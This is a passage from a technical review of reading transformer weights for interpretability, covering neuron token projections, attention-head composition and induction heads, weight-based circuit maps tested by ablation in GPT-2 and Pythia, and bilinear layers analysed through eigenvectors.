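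The stream vector that reaches a middle layer no longer resembles the token's embedding, because earlier layers have transformed it. Oskin therefore placed the same tokens in 16 other texts and averaged the vectors that entered the layer, producing a table for that layer with one vector per token. Comparing the same reading directions with this table identified 58.9% of the correct tokens. The weights contain much more information about a neuron's triggers than the vocabulary translation reveals, but extracting it requires running the model.

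For GELU neurons, this works only for the strongest triggers. When Oskin asked for the top 256 of the 512 tokens, agreement dropped below chance because GELU dips below zero. Nearly two thirds of the inputs to the model's neurons lie on the side of the dip where a more negative input gives a higher activation. Attention values don't pass through an activation function. For a channel's row of W_V, tested on 256 tokens, agreement was 84% for the top eight and 90% for the top 128.

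A correct list of a neuron's strongest triggers can still leave out most of its response. For a typical neuron, the top eight tokens account for only 18% of its total response to the 512 candidates. The top forty often have no obvious connection. One neuron, which Oskin chose because it was typical, responded to "power", "business", "York", "money", "who", "might" and "very", among others. An analyst who stops after a few related words could easily overestimate how well they describe the neuron.

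### What a token list means in early and middle layers

One of Oskin's experiments seems to contradict the chance-level results. Oskin multiplied a component's activation by 2, 4 or 8 and checked whether the tokens favoured by its writing direction rose more than those favoured by other components. They did in 97% of edits to the GELU model, including edits in the first layer, and in 94% to 97% of edits to GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The rates for the two gated models, Llama and Qwen, take the sign of the activation into account, because almost half of the components that matter for a prediction in these models have negative activations. Without that correction, the rates were 52% and 57%.

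The two findings are compatible because every direction, even a random one, has some tokens whose unembedding rows it matches best. Amplifying a component raises those tokens' logits through the direct path. The edits confirm that this path exists and that the translation predicts its effect, but they don't show that the component's function is to promote those tokens.

In early layers, the direct path is a minor part of a component's effect. When Oskin added a small vector to the stream before the third layer of the twelve-layer model, the resulting change at the end of the network had a cosine of only 0.11 with the added vector. For vectors added just before the last layer, the cosine was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of direction. Most of an early component's effect on the final stream vector therefore comes through later layers, in directions that the component's token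 list doesn't describe.

This makes vocabulary projection a reasonable first description of writing directions in the last third of a network, where Gerstner and Schütze also found their neuron case studies. In the first two thirds, a list of related words is convincing only if random directions in the same model don't produce equally coherent lists. Even methods based on behaviour find few token labels there. Oskin used 1.5 million predictions to name neurons by the predictions they contributed to most. Only 1% or 2% of neurons in the first layers contributed often enough to be named, compared with half in the ninth layer and 95% in the last. The components this method misses mostly affect the output through other components, so interpreting their writing directions requires finding out which later components read them.

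## Which later components read what a block writes?

Outside the last third of a network, a component affects predictions mostly through later components that read its output. The weights on both sides determine how strongly each of them can respond. Suppose an MLP layer has activations a, one number per neuron, and therefore adds W_out a to the stream. A later MLP layer multiplies the stream by its own input matrix, W′_in. Apart from normalisation, the earlier layer's contribution to the later neurons' inputs is

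W′_in (W_out a) = (W′_in W_out) a.

The product W′_in W_out contains the virtual weights between the two layers. Its entry in row i and column j is r_i · w_j, where r_i is the reading direction of neuron i in the later layer and w_j is the writing direction of neuron j in the earlier one. If r_i = (0, 1, 0.5) and w_j = (0, 0, 1), the virtual weight is 0.5, so an activation of 2 in neuron j adds 1 to neuron i's input.

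The formula is the same whether the layers are adjacent or ten apart, because the stream carries w_j forward unchanged. A block in between may read what neuron j wrote and cancel or transform it, but that block's output reaches neuron i through separate virtual weights. A virtual weight therefore describes only the direct path between two components. The total effect of one on the other can be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign.

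### How one attention head feeds another

An attention head multiplies the stream by W_Q, W_K and W_V, so an earlier head can affect its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues call these links Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. To see how, split the stream vector at position i into h_i, which the earlier head wrote, and y_i, which is everything else. Up to a constant factor, the later head's attention score between positions i and j is

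(y_i + h_i)ᵀ QK (y_j + h_j) = y_iᵀ QK y_j + h_iᵀ QK y_j + y_iᵀ QK h_j + h_iᵀ QK h_j.

The earlier head's output enters through the query in h_iᵀ QK y_j, which is Q-composition, and through the key in y_iᵀ QK h_j, which is K-composition. The last term uses the earlier head's output at both positions. Wang proves that its score never exceeds the score for Q- or K-composition. In GPT-2 small, its score is at most 35% of the smaller of those two scores, so ignoring it loses little.

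V-composition changes what the later head moves. Suppose the earlier head moves information from position k to position j with attention A_1(j, k), and the later head moves it on to position i with attention A_2(i, j). What arrives at position i is

Σ_j A_2(i, j) A_1(j, k) OV_2 OV_1 x_k.

A single head with attention pattern A_2 A_1 and OV matrix OV_2 OV_1 would produce the same result, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head, because the later head uses a non-linear function to convert its scores into fractions.

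The best-known product of K-composition is the induction head. After text of the form A B … A, an induction head predicts B, which lets a model continue a sequence it has seen once. A single attention layer can't do this, because the vector at B doesn't yet record that A came before it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two single-head attention layers and no MLP layers, and read the mechanism from its weights.

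In the first head, each position attends most strongly to the one before it, so the head copies A's embedding to B's position, into a separate subspace. In the second head, attention scores are largest where the query token's embedding matches the copy in that subspace at the key position. The second A therefore attends to B, and the head copies B to the output. In a simplified version of the model, training substantially changed only three numbers: one for attending to the previous item, one for the match and one for the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained these three alone, the induction head emerged slightly sooner.

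The composition score (the coupling coefficient C for pairs of heads) can reveal which later heads read what an earlier head writes. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found high K-composition scores between induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token.

### Narrow channels between distant heads

The score works less well in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. The interacting pairs belong to a known circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) for the recipient task, here with sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to".

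In this circuit, head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) detects that "John" occurs twice. It passes this information through V-composition to four inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads act through Q-composition to make head 9.9, a mover head, attend less to "John", so that 9.9 copies "Mary" to the output.

Each head can write in 64 directions, so a link that uses only one of them can be hard to detect in the overall score. Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into 64 pairs of reading and writing directions, and scored each pair separately. When scored with head 9.9, one direction of head 8.6 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's directions. The other inhibition heads each had one such dominant direction, and head 3.0 had two.

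They found no outlier for K-composition between head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and induction head 5.5. This link may use many directions at once, since Wang's scores for whole heads rank 4.11 highest for K-composition with every induction head.

To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues removed single directions from the weights and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the dominant direction of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though head 7.3 had little effect. As in the experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, a direction's strength was a poor guide to its importance. The difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the dominant direction of each inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they kept only the direction with the largest singular value.

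The channel carries the position of the name to avoid, not the name itself. Replacing an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of its dominant direction made head 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name. The multiple determined which one, regardless of which name was repeated.

Makelov and colleagues showed that such edits can mislead by activating a path that the model doesn't normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues copied the activity along the inhibition directions from one sentence into another that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name but switched the answer in 35% of cases. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the task removed 111.5% and switched the answer in 45.1% of cases. The directions from the weights thus came fairly close to the optimised one.

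The same channel limits GPT-2 small in another task, where the model sees a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and has to name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues set the activity along three inhibition directions to different values and found that each region of this three-dimensional space made head 9.9 attend to a different place in the list. With about ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the activity to the region that matched the correct answer raised accuracy for three objects from 64% to 86%, but this isn't a usable fix because it requires knowing the answer's position in advance.

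Weights can also reveal links that nobody was looking for. One direction of head 8.3 has a high score with head 9.9, yet removing that direction hardly changes performance on the recipient task. After running the model on text, Merullo and colleagues suggested that head 8.3 finds words that fit the context. For example, it attends from "eating" back to "pork", but much less from "drinking". Adding multiples of head 8.3's writing direction to the stream shifted head 9.9's attention toward such words only slightly and inconsistently, so the link's function remains uncertain.

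### Counting all shared directions equally

The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues counts all directions equally, whatever their strength. It also uses fewer weights than the composition score. For a query link, it compares only the writer's W_O with the reader's W_Q, whereas the composition score uses the full OV and QK matrices.

The comparison between the kernel and the composition score covers the 20 highest-scoring query links and the 20 highest-scoring key links in GPT-2 small. For queries, the kernel recovers links from inhibition head 8.10 to mover head 9.6 and to two backup heads that can take over 9.6's role. For keys, it recovers links from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. The composition score recovers fewer of these key links, and many of its top links connect early heads with no known role.

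In a broader test, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs by each measure and scored each ranking by how well it concentrated the 36 heads with known roles, a quarter of all heads, at the top. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.25.

| Link through | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |
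| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

By this test, the composition score is hardly better than chance on average. Applying it to W_O and the single reading matrix raises the average only to 0.303, so most of the kernel's advantage comes from weighting all directions equally. For values, two general measures of matrix similarity score above 0.4, higher than both the kernel and the composition score. The kernel also has a higher average than the composition score in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

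All these results depend on roles that researchers identified mainly through the recipient task, and the kernel misses some of the links in that task's circuit. For example, its values between duplicate-token heads and the keys of inhibition heads are low. The kernel can't easily detect narrow channels, because a single shared direction adds less than 1 to a score that can reach 64. Splitting heads into single directions is better suited to such channels.

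The kernel also shows that head 4.7 reads where many earlier heads write and writes where many later heads read. When Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the model, they found that each position in this head attends almost entirely to itself. The head might relay information to later layers, but the residual stream already does that on its own, and they leave open what the head adds.

### A map of every possible link

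Wang mapped every pair of writers and readers, including heads, neurons and the embedding, position and unembedding matrices, in seven models. The table shows the share of head pairs whose squared coefficient is at least two standard deviations above or below the average for random rotations.

| Model | Keys, above / below | Queries, above / below | Values, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
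| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three kinds of link, 70% to 89% of head pairs are far from chance, depending on the model, compared with only about 5% before training. But a pair can be far from chance without being strongly linked, because random rotations of two heads barely change their overlap. In the example pair where perfect orthogonality has a z-score of −36, a z-score of 2 means the squared coefficient is only 6% above its average over random rotations.

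For values, more pairs fall below chance than above it in every model. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that V-composition plays little role in small models, but Wang does not determine the reason.

Another caveat to the key and query results for Pythia is that these models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the matrix between them changes with the distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues list this as an obstacle to computing key and query scores. Wang's formulas use the unrotated weights, so they are exact only for a token's attention to itself.

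In GPT-2 small, the output weights of layer 0 heads overlap less than chance with the input weights of heads in layers 1 to 7, but strongly with those of heads in layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding, so layer 0 heads seem to write mainly for the end of the network. Heads in layers 2 to 6 write mostly to heads in the next one to three layers, while heads in layers 7 to 11 tend to write to parts of the residual stream that the other heads don't read.

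Most cosines between neurons match chance, but a small minority are far larger. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 pairs (about one in 4,400) have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, where chance predicts 14. Wang calls the 2,066 pairs at 0.5 or above "wires". On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

This suggests that the connections carry signals, but two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same earlier input. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing one neuron's activation and measuring the other's. The absolute cosine also doesn't distinguish a connection that excites the later neuron from one that inhibits it, and a large virtual weight may do nothing useful for the model.

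### Coupling comes early in training, separation later

Public checkpoints of the Pythia models show when this structure develops. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, 61% of Pythia-160m's key links and 73% of its query links were already above chance, and none were below. By step 4,000, 17% of key links had fallen below chance, rising to 27% by the end of training. The share of value links below chance rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end.

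Pythia-2.8B developed in the same order. At step 1,000, 56% of its value links were above chance and none were below. By the end of training, 27% were above and 50% were below. Heads may first align with a few shared directions and then move apart, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

### Selecting links and testing a group of heads

Wang drew a graph of GPT-2 small's exceptional links using the stricter baseline of trained pairs of the same kind and distance. The comparison uses each group's median and the typical deviation from it. With the mean and standard deviation, a few very strong links would have inflated the spread by up to five times and hidden 61% of the links the method selects.

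The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, then sets the cut-off so that the expected share of false links among those selected is at most 5%. A link counts as false if it is ordinary for a trained pair, even if it exists.

This left 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links. Pairs of heads eleven layers apart were about twice as likely to be linked as pairs in adjacent layers. An algorithm that finds densely connected groups divided the graph into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. In ten runs with different random seeds, all five induction heads were in the same community. Wang had identified the induction heads by running the model, but the grouping used only weights.

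To test this community of 30 heads, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens, and measured copying by how much the loss fell from the first set to the second. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, measured in nats. Normally it fell from 12.61 to 0.21. With all 30 heads frozen at their average output, it fell only from 12.41 to 11.76, a 94.7% reduction in copying. Freezing random sets of heads, with as many in each layer as the community has, reduced copying by a median of 1.9%.

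| Heads frozen | Number | Copying removed | Random heads | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 nats |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 nats |
| Remaining community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 nats |
| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 nats |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 nats |

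The whole community includes five heads already known to copy, which makes its result less surprising. The result for the other 25 is better evidence for the map. Ablating head 4.11 and the remaining 24 heads separately has small effects, but ablating them together removes 72.9% of copying, so they probably compensate for each other. Testing one head at a time would not reveal them. The result for the 24 heads alone is weaker evidence, because ablating one random set of the same size removed 36.1% of copying.

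The test gave a similarly clear result in GPT-2 medium, where ablating the community removed 93.4% of copying and ablating random heads removed 2.0%. The results were harder to interpret in other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, which left too few other heads to form a control group with the same number per layer. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads removed almost as much copying as ablating the community.

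Neurons had a smaller effect on copying. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they write into the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed 0.6% of copying and freezing the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 random neurons. The ranking therefore finds neurons that matter more for copying than random ones, but copying depends mainly on heads, so the test provides little evidence about the map's links between neurons.

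### Deleting two directions from the stream

Wang also used the map to look for directions that many heads share. For each head's W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and for the embedding, unembedding and position matrices, let M be the matrix with its stream directions as columns. The sum

S = Σ M Mᵀ / ‖M‖_F²

gives each matrix one vote, and vᵀSv adds up the squared coefficients between a unit vector v and all of them. The eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that the model's heads and interface matrices use most. From the top ten, Wang chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens, because an induction head has to find the position after an earlier occurrence. Pythia has no position matrix, so Wang estimated one by running the model on random tokens. For these models, the method doesn't rely on weights alone.

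Deleting the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the output removed 82% to 96% of copying in six models. The table compares this pair of directions with four other pairs. Activation PCA takes the directions along which stream vectors vary most, position PCA does the same for the position matrix, and the largest coordinates are those with the highest typical values. Each cell gives the share of copying removed and the added loss on ordinary text, in nats.

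| Choice of directions | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Pythia-160m | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the map | 92.3% / 1.6 | 82.5% / 3.4 | 81.8% / 1.3 | 95.8% / 8.1 | 85.9% / 9.7 | 89.5% / 8.6 |
| Activation PCA | 87.4% / 7.0 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 84.5% / 8.2 |
| Largest coordinates | 57.5% / 4.2 | 71.2% / 5.1 | −19.0% / 1.8 | 35.4% / 2.4 | 83.5% / 6.9 | 36.5% / 8.4 |
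| Position PCA | 31.3% / 0.4 | 2.3% / 0.1 | 2.0% / 0.0 | 32.1% / 4.2 | 87.9% / 6.5 | 68.1% / 9.3 |
| Random | 0.2% / 0.1 | 1.3% / 0.1 | 0.1% / 0.0 | 3.0% / 0.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

(The −19.0% arises because the deletion made the first block harder to predict and so widened the gap between the blocks.)

An increase of 8 or 9 nats leaves little of a model's ability to predict text, since guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats. In the Pythia models, the deletion therefore removed copying along with nearly everything else. In Pythia-2.8B, position PCA removed slightly more copying while adding less loss.

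The evidence for directions specific to copying is strongest in GPT-2 small. There the loss on the first block rose only from 12.56 to 12.84, while the loss on the second rose from 0.25 to 11.89. Activation PCA raised the loss on the first block to 18.40, a sign of general damage. Even in GPT-2 small, though, the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats, which makes the correct token about five times less likely on average. Wang left out GPT-Neo because deleting two random directions already removed 60% to 98% of its copying.

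Wang acknowledges that the map shows possible channels but not the signals that pass through them. The map also doesn't show what information a channel carries. Wang also acknowledges that both experiments test only copying and that the links between neurons remain largely untested. The largest model has 6.9 billion parameters.

### Starting from activations instead

One way to find out what the channels carry is to identify meaningful subspaces from activations and then use weights to connect them. Huang and Hahn (2025) carried out the first step in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. Their method assumes that some features exclude one another. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under", so the model can store all possible previous tokens in one small subspace.

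If the stream is divided correctly, the vectors within each subspace should cluster, so each should have a close neighbour. Huang and Hahn therefore rotate the stream to minimise the distance between neighbours within subspaces. They also merge any two subspaces that share too much information.

In GPT-2 small, this produced eleven subspaces after layer 4. Separate subspaces represent the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic, while two have no clear meaning. When Huang and Hahn replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another text, one subspace had almost all the effect of changing the previous token, at 3.60 compared with 0.03 for the next largest. Across five tests based on known circuits, their index of concentration averaged 0.71, where 1 means a single subspace has all the effect. Random subspaces scored 0.21.

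Huang and Hahn leave the second step to future work. They propose checking which subspaces each head's query, key and value weights read from and which one its output weights write to. If the columns of B are orthogonal unit vectors spanning a subspace, then ‖W_K B‖_F² / ‖W_K‖_F² is the share of a head's key weights that read from it. For a 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 small, the chance level would be 1/12. The resulting graph would connect kinds of information, such as "previous token" and "position", rather than heads and neurons as Wang's map does.

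The two approaches could also be checked against each other. Huang and Hahn found a 32-dimensional subspace after layer 8 of GPT-2 small that has the largest effect on where the model locates the repeated name in the recipient task. Merullo and colleagues found single directions in the inhibition heads' weights that carry the same information. If both methods are right, those directions should lie mostly inside that subspace.

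## Can the non-linear step between input and output weights be made readable?

The activation function determines which neurons respond to a signal. As a result, the product W_out W_in can predict that the block erases a signal when it doesn't, and the singular directions of the two matrices don't pair up. Some researchers have therefore replaced the activation function with a non-linear step simple enough that they can work out its effect from the weights.

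### Why explaining an ordinary layer becomes circular

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes the activations of an ordinary layer as

σ(W_in x) = m(x) ⊙ W_in x,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of m(x) is a neuron's activation divided by its input. With ReLU, it is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. An account of how the input's features determine m(x) would explain why the layer produces one output feature and not another. But the only general way to find m(x) is to compute the activations and divide them by the inputs, so the explanation requires the very computation it is supposed to explain.

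For a single ReLU neuron, m(x) depends only on whether the neuron's input is positive. That input is a plain sum, but its sign can't be divided among the parts of the sum. Suppose a ReLU neuron with no bias reads three features with weights 1, 1 and −1, and each feature is either absent or present with strength 1.

| Features present | Activation |
|---|---|
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1 |
| Third | 0 |
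| First and second | 2 |
| First and third | 0 |
| Second and third | 0 |
| All three | 1 |

In the rows with two features, the third feature cancels whichever other feature is present. Adding these pairwise effects gives an activation of 0 for all three features together, but the neuron's actual activation is 1. The effect of each feature depends on all the others at once, which Sharkey calls full nonlinearity.

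The non-linear step may be less of a problem in practice than in principle. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the input matrix of ordinary MLP layers into simple pieces and measures how strongly the pieces interact at the neurons. Most interactions were much smaller than a piece's interaction with itself. Layer 1 had many more large interactions, possibly because the method had split that layer badly. Many small interactions can still add up to a large effect.

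### From two readings to one matrix

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the Swish function. A neuron with reading directions w and v and writing direction p adds

(w · x)(v · x) p

to the stream. The layer is still non-linear, because it multiplies two readings of the same vector. But the factor that modifies v · x is now w · x, a linear function of the input, so Sharkey's circle disappears. The effect of any set of features is a sum over pairs.

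To find out what makes the layer write in a chosen direction u, take the dot product of its output with u:

Σ_j (u · p_j)(w_j · x)(v_j · x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_j (u · p_j) w_j v_jᵀ.

Q is called the interaction matrix for u. Its entry in row a and column b gives the effect of the product x_a x_b on the output.

For a single neuron with w = (1, 1), v = (1, −1) and u · p = 1, the output along u is (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) = x_1² − x_2². Both rows of w vᵀ are (1, −1). The two entries off the diagonal, −1 and 1, both multiply x_1 x_2, so they cancel. In any interaction matrix Q, only the sum of each pair of mirrored entries affects the output, so replacing both entries with their average gives a symmetric matrix, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, with the same output for every x. In the example, its rows are (1, 0) and (0, −1).

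A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors e_i at right angles to one another. With eigenvectors of length 1, the output along u becomes

λ_1 (e_1 · x)² + λ_2 (e_2 · x)² + …

The eigenvectors are the reading directions that drive the output, and each term in the output depends on only one of them. Directions with positive eigenvalues raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues lower it. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1). The first eigenvector lies halfway between w and v, and the second halfway between w and −v. If a neuron's two perpendicular reading directions both detect the same concept, the first eigenvector is therefore the direction they have in common.

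The matrix also combines neurons. Suppose a second neuron has w = v = (0, 1) and the same writing direction. It adds x_2², so the total is x_1². The only non-zero eigenvalue now belongs to (1, 0), a direction that neither neuron reads by itself, so looking at one neuron at a time would miss it.

Squaring removes the sign of a signal, which limits what a single eigenvector can do. If a layer reads and writes the same direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5, it adds 2 to a component of either 2 or −2, which strengthens the first to 4 and erases the second. To strengthen both, the layer needs either biases or a second direction that acts as a gate. With biases b and c, the product (w · x + b)(v · x + c) expands to the original product plus the linear term (c w + b v) · x and the constant bc.

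### Digits and strokes in image classifiers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the method on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer, using one dataset of handwritten digits and another of clothing pictures. They took each class's row of the output matrix as u, computed the eigenvectors and displayed them as images.

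The top eigenvectors for digits resembled a whole digit or a characteristic stroke. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors mostly represented evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Top eigenvectors from separately trained models of the same size had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

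Few eigenvectors matter much. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a digit classifier with a 300-dimensional internal vector, and the model lost less than one percent of its accuracy.

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The classifier had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear model on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the right similarity. The task suits the method unusually well because a squared dot product has the same value for a pattern and its negative.

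How readable the eigenvectors are also depends on training. Without regularisation (measures that discourage a model from memorising its training data), the eigenvectors have large weights on rarely used pixels near the image's edge. Adding random noise to the training images removed these artefacts and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In Pearce and colleagues' measurements, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, although they first describe it as reducing the number. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made little difference.

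Pearce and colleagues then used the weights to build adversarial masks, patterns that make a model misclassify an image when added to it, without any training and without running the model. Adding an eigenvector for "3" could also activate eigenvectors for other digits, since these overlap. They therefore calculated a pattern whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in the set. The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and pushed the model toward the chosen digit. In a model trained without regularisation, a mask confined to the rarely used edge pixels also worked. The eigenvectors causally affect the model's output, and they can reveal weaknesses that ordinary test images wouldn't.

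If eigenvectors act separately, it might be possible to remove one ability without damaging others. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for this in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. Suppose training minimises the squared distance between Q and a target matrix, in very small steps. The strength c_i of the i-th singular direction then changes at a rate proportional to s_i − c_i, where s_i is its target strength. This rate doesn't depend on the other directions' strengths, so setting one target to zero erases only that direction. The argument assumes that the learned directions already match the target's and that the loss acts directly on Q. Language models are trained on their predictions, so the argument doesn't necessarily apply to them. In controlled arithmetic tasks, Nema and colleagues report more selective removal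 in bilinear networks than in ReLU networks, but they don't propose bilinear layers as a general replacement.

### How a small language model handles "not"

In a model with one attention layer and one bilinear layer, tokens can again serve as the directions. Sharkey extended the path equations of Elhage and colleagues to such models. Each of the two readings can receive either the current token's embedding directly or a token copied by an attention head, so the layer's output splits into four kinds of term. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained a model of this type on simple children's stories and looked for what makes it predict a quotation mark. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for a verb of speaking, such as "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

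The eigenvectors were harder to interpret. For the output "swim", one positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water people don't swim in, such as puddles and baths. But the top positive eigenvector responded both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, perhaps because "swim" also begins "swimsuit". Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect such mixtures to be common in language, because eigenvectors must be at right angles while the features a model uses may overlap.

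Deeper models need other output directions, because tokens describe the middle layers poorly. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. In a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, also trained on children's stories, they found two nearly opposite output features in layer 4. Both are active on words like "not" and "never". One promotes words such as "good" and "safe", and the other promotes words such as "bad" and "sad".

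The layer activates the feature that promotes "good" by combining features for negation with features that promote negative words. The two kinds of feature interact strongly, but each has almost no effect alone. If the stream promotes a negative word and the current token is "not", the layer pushes the prediction toward a positive word.

The eigenvalues show the same logic. Let n and s be perpendicular directions of length 1, for negation and negative sentiment. Then

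(n · x)(s · x) = ½ (((n + s)/√2) · x)² − ½ (((n − s)/√2) · x)².

If the input has a component of 2 along s and none along n, both squares equal 2 and cancel. If it has a component of 2 along each, the first square is 8, the second is 0, and the output is 4. A combination that requires both inputs therefore appears as two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. Pearce and colleagues found eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, far larger than the rest.

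These two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for 58% of the variation, so the two eigenvectors capture the main mechanism but leave much of the variation unexplained. Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit by hand, so it doesn't show how common such clear cases are.

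A broader test covered many output features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector predicted the strength of active features with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors brought most features above 0.75. The correlations were generally lower for inactive features. They also depended heavily on how long Pearce and colleagues trained the dictionary, even though the language model stayed the same:

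| Relative training time of the dictionary | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation, two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

An analyst using a poorly trained dictionary would conclude that the layer's computations are complicated, and the reconstruction error would barely show that anything was wrong. The interaction matrix is exact for any output direction, but finding a meaningful direction still takes data.

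### What does the simpler layer cost?

Developers are unlikely to adopt a readable layer if it makes models much worse. In 2020, Noam Shazeer found that bilinear layers outperformed ordinary ReLU and GELU layers in language models and came close to SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues later found that SwiGLU needed 6% less data than a bilinear layer to reach the same loss in their six-layer model, but the bilinear layer ran faster, so both reached the same loss in the same training time.

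Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, also compared the two layers, using small image classifiers and a four-layer language model.

| Test | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer language model, loss for the same data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Six-layer language model, loss for the same training time | 1.337 | 1.336 |
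| Four-layer language model, loss | 1.907 | 1.904 |
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Clothing, accuracy | 84.6% | 86.8% |

At a larger scale, Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million parameters until they reached the same loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers needed about the same amount of data. A version that also used bilinear attention needed about 4% more data and had 10% more parameters. In earlier runs near the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for standard attention at that size. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. The performance penalty thus appears small up to 500 million parameters, but these tests don't show whether it stays small in much larger models.

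As a compromise, Abohwo and Mosen tried a gate function that is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off for large ones. Layers with this gate performed about as well as SwiGLU, and their most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. But because the gate isn't fully linear, these layers lose the main advantage of the bilinear form, which is that the eigenvectors give the layer's exact output.

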